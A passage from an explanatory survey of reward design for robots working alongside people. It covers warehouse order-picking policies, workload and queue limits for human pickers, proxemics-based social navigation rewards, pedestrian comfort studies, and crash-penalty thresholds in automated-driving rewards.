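The time penalty gives agent A little reason to be more helpful. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, adding ten steps to the end of an episode reduces A's return by less than 0.001 when that end is 500 steps away.

The manager's reward partly corrects this because it is the sum of what the workers earn on the way to the goals the manager has set. For the two pickers, the sum is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 under the better plan and 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15 under the worse one. If the items are in different zones, the manager therefore earns more by sending A to the farther one. The workers get individual rewards, which make credit assignment easier, and the manager gets something close to a team reward.

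### Pick rates in four simulated warehouses

Krnjaic and colleagues compared the learned policies with two rules that Dematic uses. Under *Follow Me*, several vehicles follow one picker along a short route that covers all their orders. The picker is always walking or picking, but may walk further than necessary. Under *Pick, Don't Move*, each picker serves the vehicles that come through one zone. Pickers walk less, but a picker in a quiet zone may have little to do.

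The table gives pick rates in order lines per hour. The results in both learned columns come from the same algorithm, Shared Experience Actor-Critic, in which each worker has its own network but also learns from the experience of others of its type. The "disjoint" warehouse has two halves joined by a passage.

| Layout | Pickers and vehicles | Follow Me | Pick, Don't Move | Learned, no manager | Learned, with manager |
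|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 and 8 | 901.3 | 783.6 | 1,019.7 | 1,028.2 |
| Medium | 6 and 12 | 1,098.1 | 982.2 | 1,185.1 | 1,242.1 |
| Large | 8 and 16 | 1,230.2 | 1,123.9 | 1,262.9 | 1,370.9 |
| Disjoint | 4 and 16 | 568.4 | 677.4 | 739.8 | 803.5 |

The policies with a manager beat both rules in every layout. In the large warehouse, they picked 11.4 per cent more than Follow Me and 22.0 per cent more than Pick, Don't Move. Follow Me does well in the large warehouse but badly in the disjoint one, where four pickers have to cover two halves, so a company that relies on such rules has to find out which one works better at each site.

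The methods in the last two columns used the same reward, so the reward can't explain the difference between their results. In the large warehouse, learning without a manager improved on Follow Me by only 2.7 per cent, and adding the manager brought a further 8.6 per cent. In the small warehouse, the manager added less than 1 per cent. The best result there, 1,053.0, came from workers that learned independently of one another without a manager.

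Krnjaic and colleagues attribute the manager's benefit to smaller sets of choices and central coordination. Coordination may well contribute more, because the masks had already reduced a picker's options in the large warehouse from 1,276 locations to at most 16, one for each vehicle. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. They also never varied the reward, so they can't show whether weighting time or deliveries differently would have worked better.

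The researchers ran a second set of tests in TA-RWARE, an open-source simulator they built for *goods-to-person* picking, in which vehicles bring containers to people at fixed stations. The "pickers" here are robots that lift containers on and off the vehicles, and the simulation leaves out the people at the stations. A vehicle earns 1 for a delivery, a picker robot earns 0.1 for loading or unloading, and each loses 0.001 per step. New requests keep arriving, so a slow vehicle also misses the chance to make more deliveries. With the best learned policies, the robots moved 66.7 order lines per hour in the small layout and 86.0 in the large one, compared with 52.7 and 67.1 under a rule that gives each task to the closest vehicle.

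All these results come from simulations without real pickers, and the pick rates are averages over the last 50 of 10,000 training episodes.

### Pickers who always go where the policy sends them

The Dematic simulator models human pickers very simply. Each picker is an agent like the vehicles, with a policy that the algorithm trains to raise the picker's return. The policy chooses a location, and the path planner moves the picker there by the shortest route. A real warehouse would have to turn that choice into an instruction to an employee, who might be tired, disagree with it or stop to help a colleague.

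The reward also does not account for effort. A picker loses 0.01 per step whether walking, lifting or standing still, so a plan that doubles one person's walking distance but saves the team a minute earns a higher total. Krnjaic and colleagues mention travel distance and employee welfare as objectives for future work.

The policies also depend on every worker in the simulation observing the current location and destination of all the others. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) write in *CARVS* that most warehouses don't track people in real time because equipping every worker with positioning hardware is expensive. They also object that Krnjaic and colleagues don't address possible collisions. The reward has no collision term, and the learned policies leave all movement to the path planner.

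CARVS is a planning algorithm that doesn't learn from a reward and needs much less information about people, only a signal for whether each robot is busy with a person. That signal matters in narrow aisles, where a robot waiting for a picker blocks everything behind it. CARVS checks whether each robot can still reach its goal, swaps tasks between robots that are in each other's way, and sends blocked robots to a waiting point. In a large simulated layout with 100 robots, these measures at least doubled the number of completed tasks.

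The layouts and task records for that test came from real warehouses, but the people were again simulated. Every loading or unloading operation in the simulation took exactly ten seconds, even though Li and colleagues stress how unpredictable people are.

### Charging for people's attention

A reward can also include a penalty for how a team uses people. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such a reward in *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*. Their simulated drones and ground vehicles inspect scattered sites, while human operators at a base take control of one robot at a time. The robots can work alone, but a suitable operator makes them faster and less likely to break down.

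The whole team receives one reward each second:

r_t = Σ_{j in C} v_j ℓ_j − 0.01 × (Σ_{j in P} v_j) / V_0 − C_switch − C_incompat − C_conflict

The first sum covers the tasks C completed in that second. Each has a value v_j, and ℓ_j is 1 until the task's deadline and decays exponentially afterwards. The second sum covers the released tasks P that are still unfinished, as a share of the mission's total value V_0. The last three terms penalize moving an operator from one robot to another, choosing incompatible assignments, and conflicts over control, which presumably arise when two operators select the same robot.

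Suppose a task is worth 10 points in a mission worth 100, and the timescale for late work is 100 seconds. If the team finishes the task 50 seconds late, it receives 10 × e^(−0.5), or about 6.1 points. The penalty for leaving the task unfinished is only 0.001 per second, so the team loses most of its points for lateness through the smaller reward at the end. The Dematic reward has no deadlines, so an urgent order earns the same reward as any other.

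The simulated operators also build up fatigue as they work, which makes their help less beneficial. Rest reduces fatigue, and an operator's policy can choose it. But the reward has no term for fatigue itself. Resting increases the reward only if the team then completes more valuable work, so strain that harmed an operator without affecting the mission wouldn't lower the reward.

Yuan and colleagues measured the share of the mission's value that each team achieved, with deductions for lateness. Their method, CommHG, scored highest in the medium and large missions. In the large one, with 16 robots, six operators and 112 tasks, it led the next best method by about 10 percentage points. In the small mission, an earlier method, ATA-HRL, scored higher than CommHG.

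These results provide little evidence about whether the switching penalty helped. The paper doesn't give the size of the three penalties, and its additional tests removed parts of the communication system but no reward terms. The largest effect in those tests, about 22 percentage points when communication was poor, came from letting each robot's network account for which messages had arrived.

A penalty for switching could even be harmful in a warehouse, because it would discourage a useful habit. *Picking the Best Bot*, a mathematical study of order picking, compared pickers who stay with one robot for a whole order with pickers who move between robots. INFORMS (2026), in *Finding the Best Ways for Humans and Robots to Work Together Requires "Swarm" Thinking*, reports that moving between robots was more productive under many realistic conditions. Yuan's operators need time to take over a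 machine in the middle of a task, whereas a picker who has just loaded one vehicle can turn to the next.

### Workload in the reward

Smit, Bukhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Efficient and Fair Policies for Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative Human-Robot Order Picking*, put the pickers' workload directly into the reward. They worked with Vanderlande, another maker of warehouse systems, on supermarket warehouses, where a case of drinks can weigh 10 or 15 times as much as a box of crisps. The vehicles follow fixed lists of stops, and a central policy decides where each picker goes next. It receives two rewards at each decision:

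R_efficiency = T_{t−1} − T_t

R_fairness = σ_{t−1} − σ_t

T is the time on the clock, and σ is the standard deviation of the total weight each picker has lifted so far. Suppose one of two pickers has lifted 100 kg and the other 140 kg, so σ is 20. If the first picker takes the next 10 kg item, σ falls to 15 and the fairness reward is +5. If the second picker takes it, σ rises to 25 and the reward is −5.

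When the rewards for a whole run are added up without discounting, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The remaining terms are minus the total time and minus the final spread in weight, the two quantities the researchers wanted to reduce.

Smit and colleagues trained a set of policies with different balances between speed, measured in seconds, and an even workload, measured in kilograms. They kept those that no other policy beat on both measures, so that a manager could choose among them. In large warehouses, some of these policies were 20 per cent more efficient than the company's own method and also reduced the spread in workload by 90 per cent.

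The simulated pickers were also more realistic than Dematic's. Their walking speeds varied, and about once in 50 picks they were delayed by around a minute, which could represent a short break or an item that was hard to reach. Simulated picks averaged 11.3 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds in the company's records. But the pickers still went wherever the policy sent them. Equal weight is also only one idea of fairness, since it ignores walking distance and whether a picker has a bad back.

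*Human Aspects in Collaborative Order Picking* included human stress and recovery, estimated from sensor data, in the reward for its robots, which could assign short breaks as well as orders. The learned policy reduced the time people spent under stress by up to 50 per cent compared with other policies, at a similar level of efficiency. A warehouse using this reward would need to monitor stress continuously, which the workers may not want.

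### A limit in place of a price

Adding a workload term to the reward requires someone to decide how much throughput to give up for each unit of strain avoided. A designer can instead set a limit and let training determine its weight. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania, takes this approach. The policy sends storage containers called totes to human or robot stations, which move the items into fewer totes to free up space. The main reward is the number of totes emptied per hour. The constraints include limits of 150 totes in the queues at human stations and 750 at robot stations.

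Training alternates between two steps. A learner finds a good policy for the reward

r_0 + Σ_i λ_i × (unused allowance under limit i)

and then a "regulator" adjusts the weights λ_i. If the policy broke a limit, that weight rises, and if the policy had room to spare, the weight falls. The table compares the outcome with other methods in a simulator that the researchers calibrated with operational data. A negative number in the third column means that the human stations had more work than the limit allows.

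| Method | Totes emptied per hour | Spare capacity at human stations | Met every limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput reward only | 61.81 | −563.23 | No |
| Adjusted weights | 20.52 | 83.21 | Yes |
| Hand-written rules | 9.05 | 73.88 | Yes |
| Fixed penalties | 7.53 | −216.51 | No |
| Fixed weights | 0.00 | −495.20 | No |

The policy trained on throughput alone sent almost everything to people. Average queues, calculated from its spare capacity, were about 713 totes at human stations and 6 at robot stations. Unlike robots, people can handle any item, so loading the human stations was the easiest way to get a high score. Fixed weights and penalties failed to prevent this, and the policies trained with them emptied fewer totes than the hand-written rules.

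The adjusted weights kept the system within the limits and gave more than twice the throughput of those rules, but only a third of the unlimited policy's. The average queue at human stations was about 67 totes, less than half the limit, so a better policy within the same limits may exist. The method guarantees only that the limits hold on average over a mixture of policies, so a single policy from the mixture may break one. Sengupta and colleagues did find single policies that met every limit in repeated training runs.

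A queue limit protects people from only one kind of overload. A station with 100 totes waiting can be within the limit even if the person working there has not had a pause all day.

### Evidence from working warehouses

No published trial appears to have used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to direct real pickers through a shift. The evidence from real sites concerns other ways of organising the work. Automated Warehouse's *LogisALL doubles productivity in trial with Floatic picking robots* describes a test of assistance robots at a fulfilment centre in Incheon, South Korea. The doubling is the companies' own figure for a commercial product, so it is not evidence for or against any particular reward.

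*Human-Centric Order Picking*, conducted with a large e-commerce company, studied warehouses where robots bring the shelves to people, as in TA-RWARE. Pickers there no longer walk, but they become the bottleneck and do intense, repetitive work in one place, which often harms their physical and mental health. The study proposes predicting each picker's speed and consistency and assigning robots accordingly. This would make the model of the pickers more accurate, but a policy rewarded only for throughput could use the same predictions to give the fastest people the most work.

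An experiment with order pickers is relevant to the assumption that people go where a policy sends them. *Robots, With Humans in Tow, Are More Productive* (MH&L News, 2024), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that productivity was 8.3 per cent higher when people led and the robots followed than when the robots led. This difference is about as large as the benefit of the manager in Dematic's large warehouse, where the manager gave pickers less say over where to go. Dematic's simulated pickers don't work more slowly when they have less control, so training on their pick rate can't take account of this effect.

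## Mobile robots rewarded for moving considerately among pedestrians

A visitor who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor only wants to get past it. Unlike a warehouse picker and a vehicle filling an order together, they have no shared task. The delivery robot's reward needs some measure of how much the robot bothers people. Designers mostly use distance, which is easy for a robot to measure but a rather poor guide to how comfortable people say they feel.

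### The usual reward and the price of a close pass

Most rewards for navigation in crowds combine the same few terms. The robot receives a large reward for reaching its goal and a large penalty for a collision. It also receives a small penalty for each moment it spends within a set *discomfort distance* of someone without touching them. A progress term rewards movement towards the goal. Some designers add a smoothness term that penalises abrupt movements, because people find these hard to predict.

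Two systems from 2026 give very different weights to similar reward terms. JESSI, described in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026), steers a robot from raw laser range readings. H2INT, described in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses only the robot's own state and the relative positions of nearby people.

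| Term | JESSI | H2INT |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | +1 | +10 |
| Collision with a person | −0.5 | −20 |
| Discomfort charge at distance d | (0.2 − d) × step length / 2, within 0.2 m | 10 × (0.25 − d), within 0.25 m |
| Progress | 0.03 × distance gained | 4 × distance gained, but nothing within 0.25 m of a person |
| Smoothness | Penalty for turning fast | None |
| Time | None | −0.025 per step |

At 0.1 m from a person, JESSI's robot loses 0.1 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.0125 per step, or 1.25 per cent of the reward for arriving. H2INT's robot loses 1.5 per step, or 15 per cent. JESSI's steps last a quarter of a second, so its penalty is 5 per cent of the arrival reward per second. Shen and colleagues don't give H2INT's step length, but its steps would have to last three seconds for the penalties per second to match.

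The progress terms widen the difference, because JESSI's robot keeps earning reward for progress while it squeezes past someone and H2INT's robot does not. H2INT's robot therefore loses another 4 points for every metre it covers that close to a person.

Suppose each robot is 5 metres from its goal and moving at 1 metre per second, with quarter-second steps and a discount factor of 0.99. It can either pass 0.1 metres from a person for half a second, or keep clear and arrive a second later.

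| | Cost of the close pass | Cost of arriving a second later |
|---|---|---|
| JESSI | 0.025 | About 0.04 |
| H2INT | 3 for closeness and 2 for lost progress | About 1 |

If a robot could be sure of not touching anyone, JESSI's reward would favour squeezing past people, while H2INT's would favour waiting or going round them. In practice the risk of a collision also discourages close passes, and JESSI's robots behaved better than its small penalty for such passes suggests. In simulated tests with up to ten people, they hit someone in at most 0.3 per cent of journeys and stayed more than half a metre from everyone for 88 to 90 per cent of the way.

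Halving the time step would double the penalty per second under H2INT's formula but leave it unchanged under JESSI's, because JESSI's formula includes the step length.

H2INT's progress rule also has a loophole. Within 0.25 m of a person, the robot loses no progress reward for moving backwards. In principle, it could back up next to someone and then earn reward for covering the same ground again once it was further from them, much like the simulated bicycle that circled its starting point. H2INT's robots reached their goals in 88 to 99 per cent of tests, so this doesn't seem to have happened.

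### Personal space as a cost

With a discomfort distance of 0.2 m, a robot 0.3 m away counts as no more bothersome than one on the far side of the hall. *Proxemics*, the theory of personal space that the anthropologist Edward Hall developed in the 1960s, is more gradual. It divides the area around a person into intimate, personal, social and public zones, from nearest to farthest. The distances vary with culture and setting, and intrusions make people uncomfortable.

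Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, turned the four zones into a reward. They first give each person a cost that depends on the distance d:

φ(d) = Σ_k A_k exp(−(d − μ_k)² / 2σ_k²)

Each zone k adds a bell-shaped curve of height A_k, centred at a distance μ_k, with a width set by σ_k.

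| Zone | Centre μ | Width σ | Height A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 m | 0.2 m | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 m | 0.3 m | 0.30 |
| Social | 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.6 m | 0.9 m | 0.05 |

The curves overlap, so the total falls gradually, from about 0.62 at the person's position to 0.42 at 0.45 m, 0.22 at 1 m and 0.05 at 2.6 m.

Where several people are close together, their individual penalties add up to S, and the combined penalty is 1 − e^(−S), which stays below 1. The penalty is 0.19 at a spot 1 m from one person and 0.35 at a spot 1 m from each of two people. This discourages the robot from cutting between two people who are talking, even though it cannot recognize a conversation.

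The robot's own cost C_t is a weighted average of these values over everything within 5 metres of it. Nearer spots count for slightly more; a spot 1 m away has 96 per cent of the weight of the robot's own position. C_t therefore depends more on how much of the surrounding area people occupy than on how close the nearest person is.

Finally, the robot earns reward for lowering this cost and loses reward for raising it:

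r_t = −λ(C_t − C_{t−1}), with λ = 15

This is added to a progress reward of 1 per metre, and the robot also receives 10 for arriving and −10 for a collision.

Because the formula uses the change in the cost C, the robot regains lost reward when it moves away from a person. Suppose C rises from 0.10 to 0.16 as the robot approaches someone and falls back to 0.10 four steps later. The robot loses 15 × 0.06 = 0.9 and then regains 0.9. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Soualhi and colleagues used, the regained reward is worth about 0.865, so the whole encounter lowers the robot's discounted return by only about 0.035. JESSI and H2INT penalize every step near a person and never give back the lost reward.

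The reward is very nearly potential-based shaping with −15C as the potential, and exact potential-based shaping would leave the best policy unchanged. Unlike the exact form, this reward doesn't multiply the new potential by γ, which adds a small penalty of 0.15 × C_t per step. It also doesn't give back the remaining penalty on the last step, so the robot loses more if its journey ends in a crowd. In theory, then, the reward mostly affects how the robot learns and has only a small effect on which route is best.

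### What the proxemic reward changed in simulation

Soualhi and colleagues tested the reward with two existing learning methods, AttnGraph and MultiSoc. Both represent the robot and the people around it as a graph and learn which connections matter most. MultiSoc can also control several robots at once. The researchers trained each method with no social term, with the proxemic reward, with an earlier reward based on distance, and with one that penalises moving quickly towards people.

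The robot shared its space with 15 simulated people. In *circle crossing*, people started around a circle and headed for the opposite side, so their paths met in the middle. In *corridor*, everyone moved through a corridor-like space. The results are averages over three training runs, with 100 test journeys each. Each cell gives the value without a social term, then the value with the proxemic reward.

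| Method and scenario | Success | Collisions | Closest distance | Time within 0.45 m | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, circle | 83%, 87% | 13%, 12% | 0.48 m, 0.65 m | 11.1%, 6.6% | 11.5 s, 12.0 s |
| MultiSoc, circle | 88%, 89% | 11%, 10% | 0.48 m, 0.58 m | 12.5%, 9.2% | 10.7 s, 11.7 s |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 72%, 74% | 27%, 23% | 0.16 m, 0.67 m | 10.9%, 5.5% | 13.4 s, 14.4 s |
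| MultiSoc, corridor | 60%, 80% | 38%, 20% | 0.19 m, 0.71 m | 10.1%, 8.2% | 12.4 s, 14.5 s |

The robots kept further from people in all four cases, and their journeys took between half a second and two seconds longer. They also moved more smoothly, although the reward has no smoothness term. This is a bigger change than we would expect from the refund argument, possibly because training ended before the robots had found the best policy, so guidance during learning still affected their behaviour.

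The two earlier rewards were less consistent. With the distance-based reward, MultiSoc's success rate in circle crossing fell to 81 per cent, below its result with no social term. The velocity-based reward worked almost as well as the proxemic one for MultiSoc in the corridor, with a 77 per cent success rate and a closest distance of 0.61 m, but AttnGraph's success rate there fell to 59 per cent.

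Robots trained to respect personal space still hit someone in 10 to 23 per cent of journeys. The closest distance and the time within 0.45 m are measured only for successful journeys, so they exclude collisions, surely the worst intrusions. The paper calls 0.45 m the limit of the personal zone, but robotics researchers often use that distance for Hall's intimate zone. The results therefore cover serious intrusions but leave out most of what Hall meant by personal space.

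The researchers also varied the design, using circle crossing throughout:

- **Weight:** A larger λ made the robots keep further away, but beyond a certain point they became so cautious that they reached their goals less often.
- **Crowd size:** More people meant less success and closer encounters, though robots trained with the proxemic reward still kept a larger distance.
- **Field of view:** Robots with a narrow or short field of view succeeded less often, probably because they noticed people too late.
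- **Shape:** Costs that depended only on distance worked better than costs aligned with the direction in which each person was walking.

The result for shape is surprising, because a directional cost seems to describe discomfort more realistically. A robot crossing just in front of someone is presumably more annoying than one passing behind, and planning methods that don't learn often use directional costs. With the directional version, AttnGraph's robots spent 11.7 per cent of their time within 0.45 m of someone and MultiSoc's spent 13.8 per cent, no better than with no social term. Soualhi and colleagues think the directional cost is harder to learn from because it changes too abruptly when people turn.

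### A separate penalty for each person

Soualhi's reward gives everyone the same personal space. Flögel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Socially Integrated Navigation*, object to this because some people mind a close robot more than others. In their reward, each nearby person i in effect scores the robot separately:

R_i = −0.052 × |v_i − v_0| − 1.1 (if the robot is inside person i's own personal space)

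where v_i is the person's speed and v_0 the robot's. The robot receives the weighted average over the M people within a certain radius:

R_social = (1/M) Σ_i λ_i R_i

The robot also earns a reward of 4 for reaching its goal, loses 4 for colliding or running out of time, and earns or loses small amounts as it moves towards or away from the goal.

The speed term encourages the robot to match the pace of the people around it, but doesn't measure how the robot affects their pace. Suppose someone walking at 1 metre per second slows to 0.4 because the robot is in the way. If the robot also slows to 0.4, the difference is zero and so is the penalty, although the robot has still delayed the person. The term did help with training. All 15 runs with it produced a robot that could do the task, compared with one of 15 without it.

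Averaging the penalties over nearby people also makes the penalty for intruding on one person's space smaller when others are around. If that person is the only one nearby, the penalty is 1.1 per step of 0.2 seconds, so four steps outweigh the reward for arriving. If four other people are also nearby and the robot doesn't bother them, the penalty for the same intrusion is only 0.22 per step, though the person presumably minds just as much. Adding the penalties instead would avoid this, but the total would then grow with the size of the crowd, and the robot might avoid busy places altogether.

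The weights λ_i let a designer penalize the robot more for intruding on some people than on others. Flögel and colleagues suggest weighting people by how close they are. A hospital might instead want to protect patients more than staff. If patients have a weight of 2 and staff a weight of 1, the robot can intrude on a nurse for twice as long as on a patient for the same penalty, so when it has to bother someone, it will tend to choose the nurse. The robot would need some way to tell patients from staff. Equal weights remove that need, but they make no allowance for a person on crutches who can't easily step aside.

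The robot can't see how much personal space each person wants, so it has to infer this from the last three seconds of people's movements. Flögel and colleagues tested this in a circle crossing with eight agents, where each person's space extended between 0 and 0.8 m. They compared the robot with one that had learned to keep a fixed distance of 0.2 m from everyone. Over 100 journeys, the adaptive robot intruded on someone's space 34 times, while the fixed-distance robot did so 632 times with the same three seconds of history and 197 times without it.

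Much of that gap arises because the fixed-distance robot was not penalised in training for passing 0.5 m from someone who wanted 0.8 m, which the test counted as an intrusion. People's journeys took 10 per cent longer than the ideal with either robot, so the adaptive one didn't save them any time.

Tretter, Flögel and colleagues (2025), in *SINRL*, used almost the same reward with a *spiking* neural network, which passes information in brief pulses and could save energy on specialised chips. They compared it with SARL, a learning method from 2019 that treats everyone alike. When they trained and tested both in circle crossing, their robot caused 27 intrusions and SARL's caused 203. When they used random starting points and goals instead, their robot caused 40 intrusions and SARL's caused 72, but SARL's robot reached its goal in 96 per cent of journeys, compared with 89 per cent for theirs.

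Researchers also disagree about how gradual the penalty should be. Flögel and colleagues report that a fixed penalty for any intrusion worked better than one that grew with the depth of the intrusion. Soualhi and colleagues argue that such all-or-nothing signals are hard to learn from, but they didn't test Flögel's reward, so their experiments don't settle the question.

### Simulated people who make way, and people who don't

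All of these robots learned among simulated people, whose behaviour affects which actions earn reward. If the people always make way, a robot can get through by driving straight at them. If they never make way, a dense crowd may leave no safe path, and the robot may stand still to avoid the collision penalty. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*.

Many simulators move people using *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA). Each simulated person chooses a velocity that avoids collisions over the next few seconds, assuming that everyone else will do their share to avoid them. In Flögel's simulator, people made between 30 and 70 per cent of the effort to avoid a collision. In an example from Tretter and colleagues, SARL's robot took advantage of this cooperation by driving mostly at top speed, reaching the middle of the circle first and forcing the others off their paths.

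JESSI took the opposite approach. The simulated people couldn't see the robot during training, so it had to do all the dodging, but they could see it during testing. The robots still ran out of time in no more than 4 per cent of journeys in cluttered spaces, so training with people who don't yield doesn't necessarily make a robot freeze. In the same tests, a planning method called DRA-MPPI ran out of time in 18.5 per cent of journeys. It calculates the risk of collision for many possible paths, and when its predictions of where people would go were too uncertain, it rated every path as dangerous.

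H2INT varies how people respond to the robot. At the start of each journey, the simulator gives each person a different probability of responding, drawn from a range around a chosen average. It repeatedly uses that probability to decide whether a person who could see the robot takes it into account. A person's behaviour changes only after the same new result comes up several times in a row, so nobody switches back and forth at every step. The robot is never told who is responding and has to judge from how people move.

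Training starts with an average probability of 0.8 that a pedestrian responds. Each time the robot succeeds often enough, the simulator lowers the average, until nobody responds. Robots trained this way improved faster and more steadily than robots trained without the gradual change.

Shen and colleagues compared H2INT with several other methods in circle crossings with 20 people, and ran 500 tests for each setting. The table gives success rates for H2INT, for SARL and for a robot that used ORCA itself.

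| Average probability of responding | H2INT | ORCA | SARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99% | 97% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 91% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 78% | 73% |
| 0 | 95% | 69% | 53% |

ORCA did almost as well as H2INT when most people responded to the robot, but when nobody did, ORCA failed in almost a third of tests and SARL in almost half. A test in which everyone makes way can therefore hide large differences between robots. With 30 unresponsive people, H2INT's success rate fell to 88 per cent, and every failure was a collision rather than a timeout.

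It isn't clear how much of H2INT's lead comes from its varied pedestrians. The researchers tested the effect of removing parts of its neural network, but not of changing the pedestrians it trained with. The simulated pedestrians' probability of responding to the robot also doesn't depend on what the robot does, although their paths do once they respond. A real person may be less willing to step aside for a robot that has just cut them off.

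Shen and colleagues also ran H2INT on a physical robot in an exhibition venue. They illustrate one run, in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone. They say this shows the system can operate on real sensor data, and that larger field trials are still needed. Van Der Meer and colleagues ran JESSI on two physical robots. Neither team reports asking people nearby how they felt about the robots.

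### Asking pedestrians

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, asked people how comfortable they felt when a robot passed them. They had 32 volunteers walk along a hallway 3.2 metres wide while a small wheeled robot came towards them and steered past. An operator drove the robot by remote control, though the volunteers believed it was moving on its own. It moved at 1.4 metres per second, about walking pace, for half of the volunteers and at 2.8 metres per second for the other half. Each person met the robot five times and rated their comfort from 1 to 5, which gave 158 usable encounters.

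Comfort averaged 4.04 with the slower robot and 3.56 with the faster one. It rose sharply as the closest distance increased to around half a metre, then levelled off. Comfort was most strongly linked to *projected time to collision*, which is how long the robot and the person would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the link was 0.27 for the shortest time to collision, 0.22 for the closest distance and 0.21 for speed, so none of these explains comfort well by itself.

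Jafari and colleagues then tried to predict whether a person would give a comfort rating of at least 4. The simplest rule was to predict comfort whenever the robot stayed at least 1 metre away. The table covers the 145 encounters with complete data.

| | Person comfortable | Person not comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stayed at least 1 m away | 47 | 15 |
| Robot came closer | 48 | 35 |

The rule was right in 82 cases, or 57 per cent. Always predicting comfort would have been right in 95. People were comfortable more often when the robot stayed at least 1 metre away (76 per cent) than when it came closer (58 per cent), but most of the passes that the rule rejected didn't bother the person.

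A combined score that also used speed, time to collision and the shape of the robot's path was right in 96 cases, only one more than always predicting comfort. It was better at identifying uncomfortable encounters, catching 32 of the 50. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same data. The volunteers were also young, averaging 26, and most already knew about mobile robots, so older people in a hospital corridor might well feel differently.

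These findings cast doubt on the usual discomfort distances. Comfort in the hallway was already dropping at around half a metre, whereas JESSI and H2INT apply no discomfort penalty until the robot is within 0.2 or 0.25 m of a pedestrian. Half a metre isn't a universal threshold, because the hallway robot was faster than many simulated ones and the studies may measure distance from different points. But a limit of 0.2 m mostly just prevents near-collisions.

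Few other studies help settle the matter. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) collected pedestrians' ratings of several navigation methods and notes that such surveys are rare. In *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), people rated 24 experiments with real robots for qualities such as friendliness and smoothness, but they watched animations of the paths from above. They might have judged the encounters differently if a robot had been coming towards them.

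Researchers also have no agreed way to score how considerately a robot moves. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, compared more than 100 studies that used deep reinforcement learning and found no standard social measures. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for real service robots, still treats the choice of measures as an open research problem. Its list includes the average closest distance and the time spent in each of Hall's zones.

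Jafari and colleagues suggest using their combined score as a reward. Like other rewards fitted to examples, it might misjudge movements unlike any the volunteers experienced. A smaller change would be to add time to collision to a distance-based reward. Soualhi's proxemic reward has no term for speed, so it penalises passing someone at 2.8 metres per second about as much as passing at 1.4. Even so, it raised AttnGraph's average time to collision in circle crossing from 1.83 to 2.38 seconds. That is a reason to expect people to prefer robots trained with it, but Soualhi and colleagues have not yet run their planned study of human preferences.

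## Automated cars whose rewards price risk and influence other drivers

The size of the collision penalty matters far more in a driving reward than in one for a delivery robot moving at walking pace, because a car can kill, while the robot seldom does much harm when it bumps into someone. Cars also share the road with drivers who react to them, so a car rewarded for arriving quickly may gain by making another driver brake. Two older studies, one on each problem, are still useful because newer driving rewards and planners have not fully solved either.

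### The break-even crash probability

Suppose a completed trip pays s, a crash costs c and staying parked pays 0. If the car crashes with probability q, the expected return from setting off is

(1 − q)s − qc

This is positive whenever

q < s / (s + c)

JESSI, the pedestrian-avoiding robot described earlier, has s = 1 for arriving and c = 0.5 for hitting someone, which gives a threshold of two thirds. Ignoring smaller terms, a car with that reward should set off even with a 60 per cent chance of crashing, because its expected reward is positive (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1). H2INT's values of 10 and 20 give a threshold of one third.

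A road car needs a much lower threshold. At break-even it completes c/s trips for every crash, so a limit of one crash per 100,000 completed trips requires c to be 100,000 times s. To avoid guessing such ratios, Knox, Allievi and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death, was $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 and we count only fatal crashes, each killing one person, the break-even probability is about 1 in 580,000.

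The threshold doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, because the car usually has safer options than setting off recklessly, such as slowing down or waiting for a larger gap. If a safer option gets it to the destination without losing other reward, even a small crash penalty makes that option better.

This defence of a small penalty fails when caution reduces the reward. If waiting reduces the reward by d and lowers the crash probability by Δq, the car gains by waiting only when Δq(s + c) exceeds d. With s = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.03, it would accept an extra 1 per cent chance of crashing to avoid the wait. The defence also fails when there is no safe way to finish the trip, as on an icy road, or when the learner hasn't found one yet.

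### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected venues on automated driving. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and wrote to the authors for missing details. A reward that fails any of the first four checks below is flawed, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

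| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Does it contain a loophole that the car learns to exploit? | One mild case and no catastrophic ones |
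| Does it leave out something important? | No count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Is the description of the task incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

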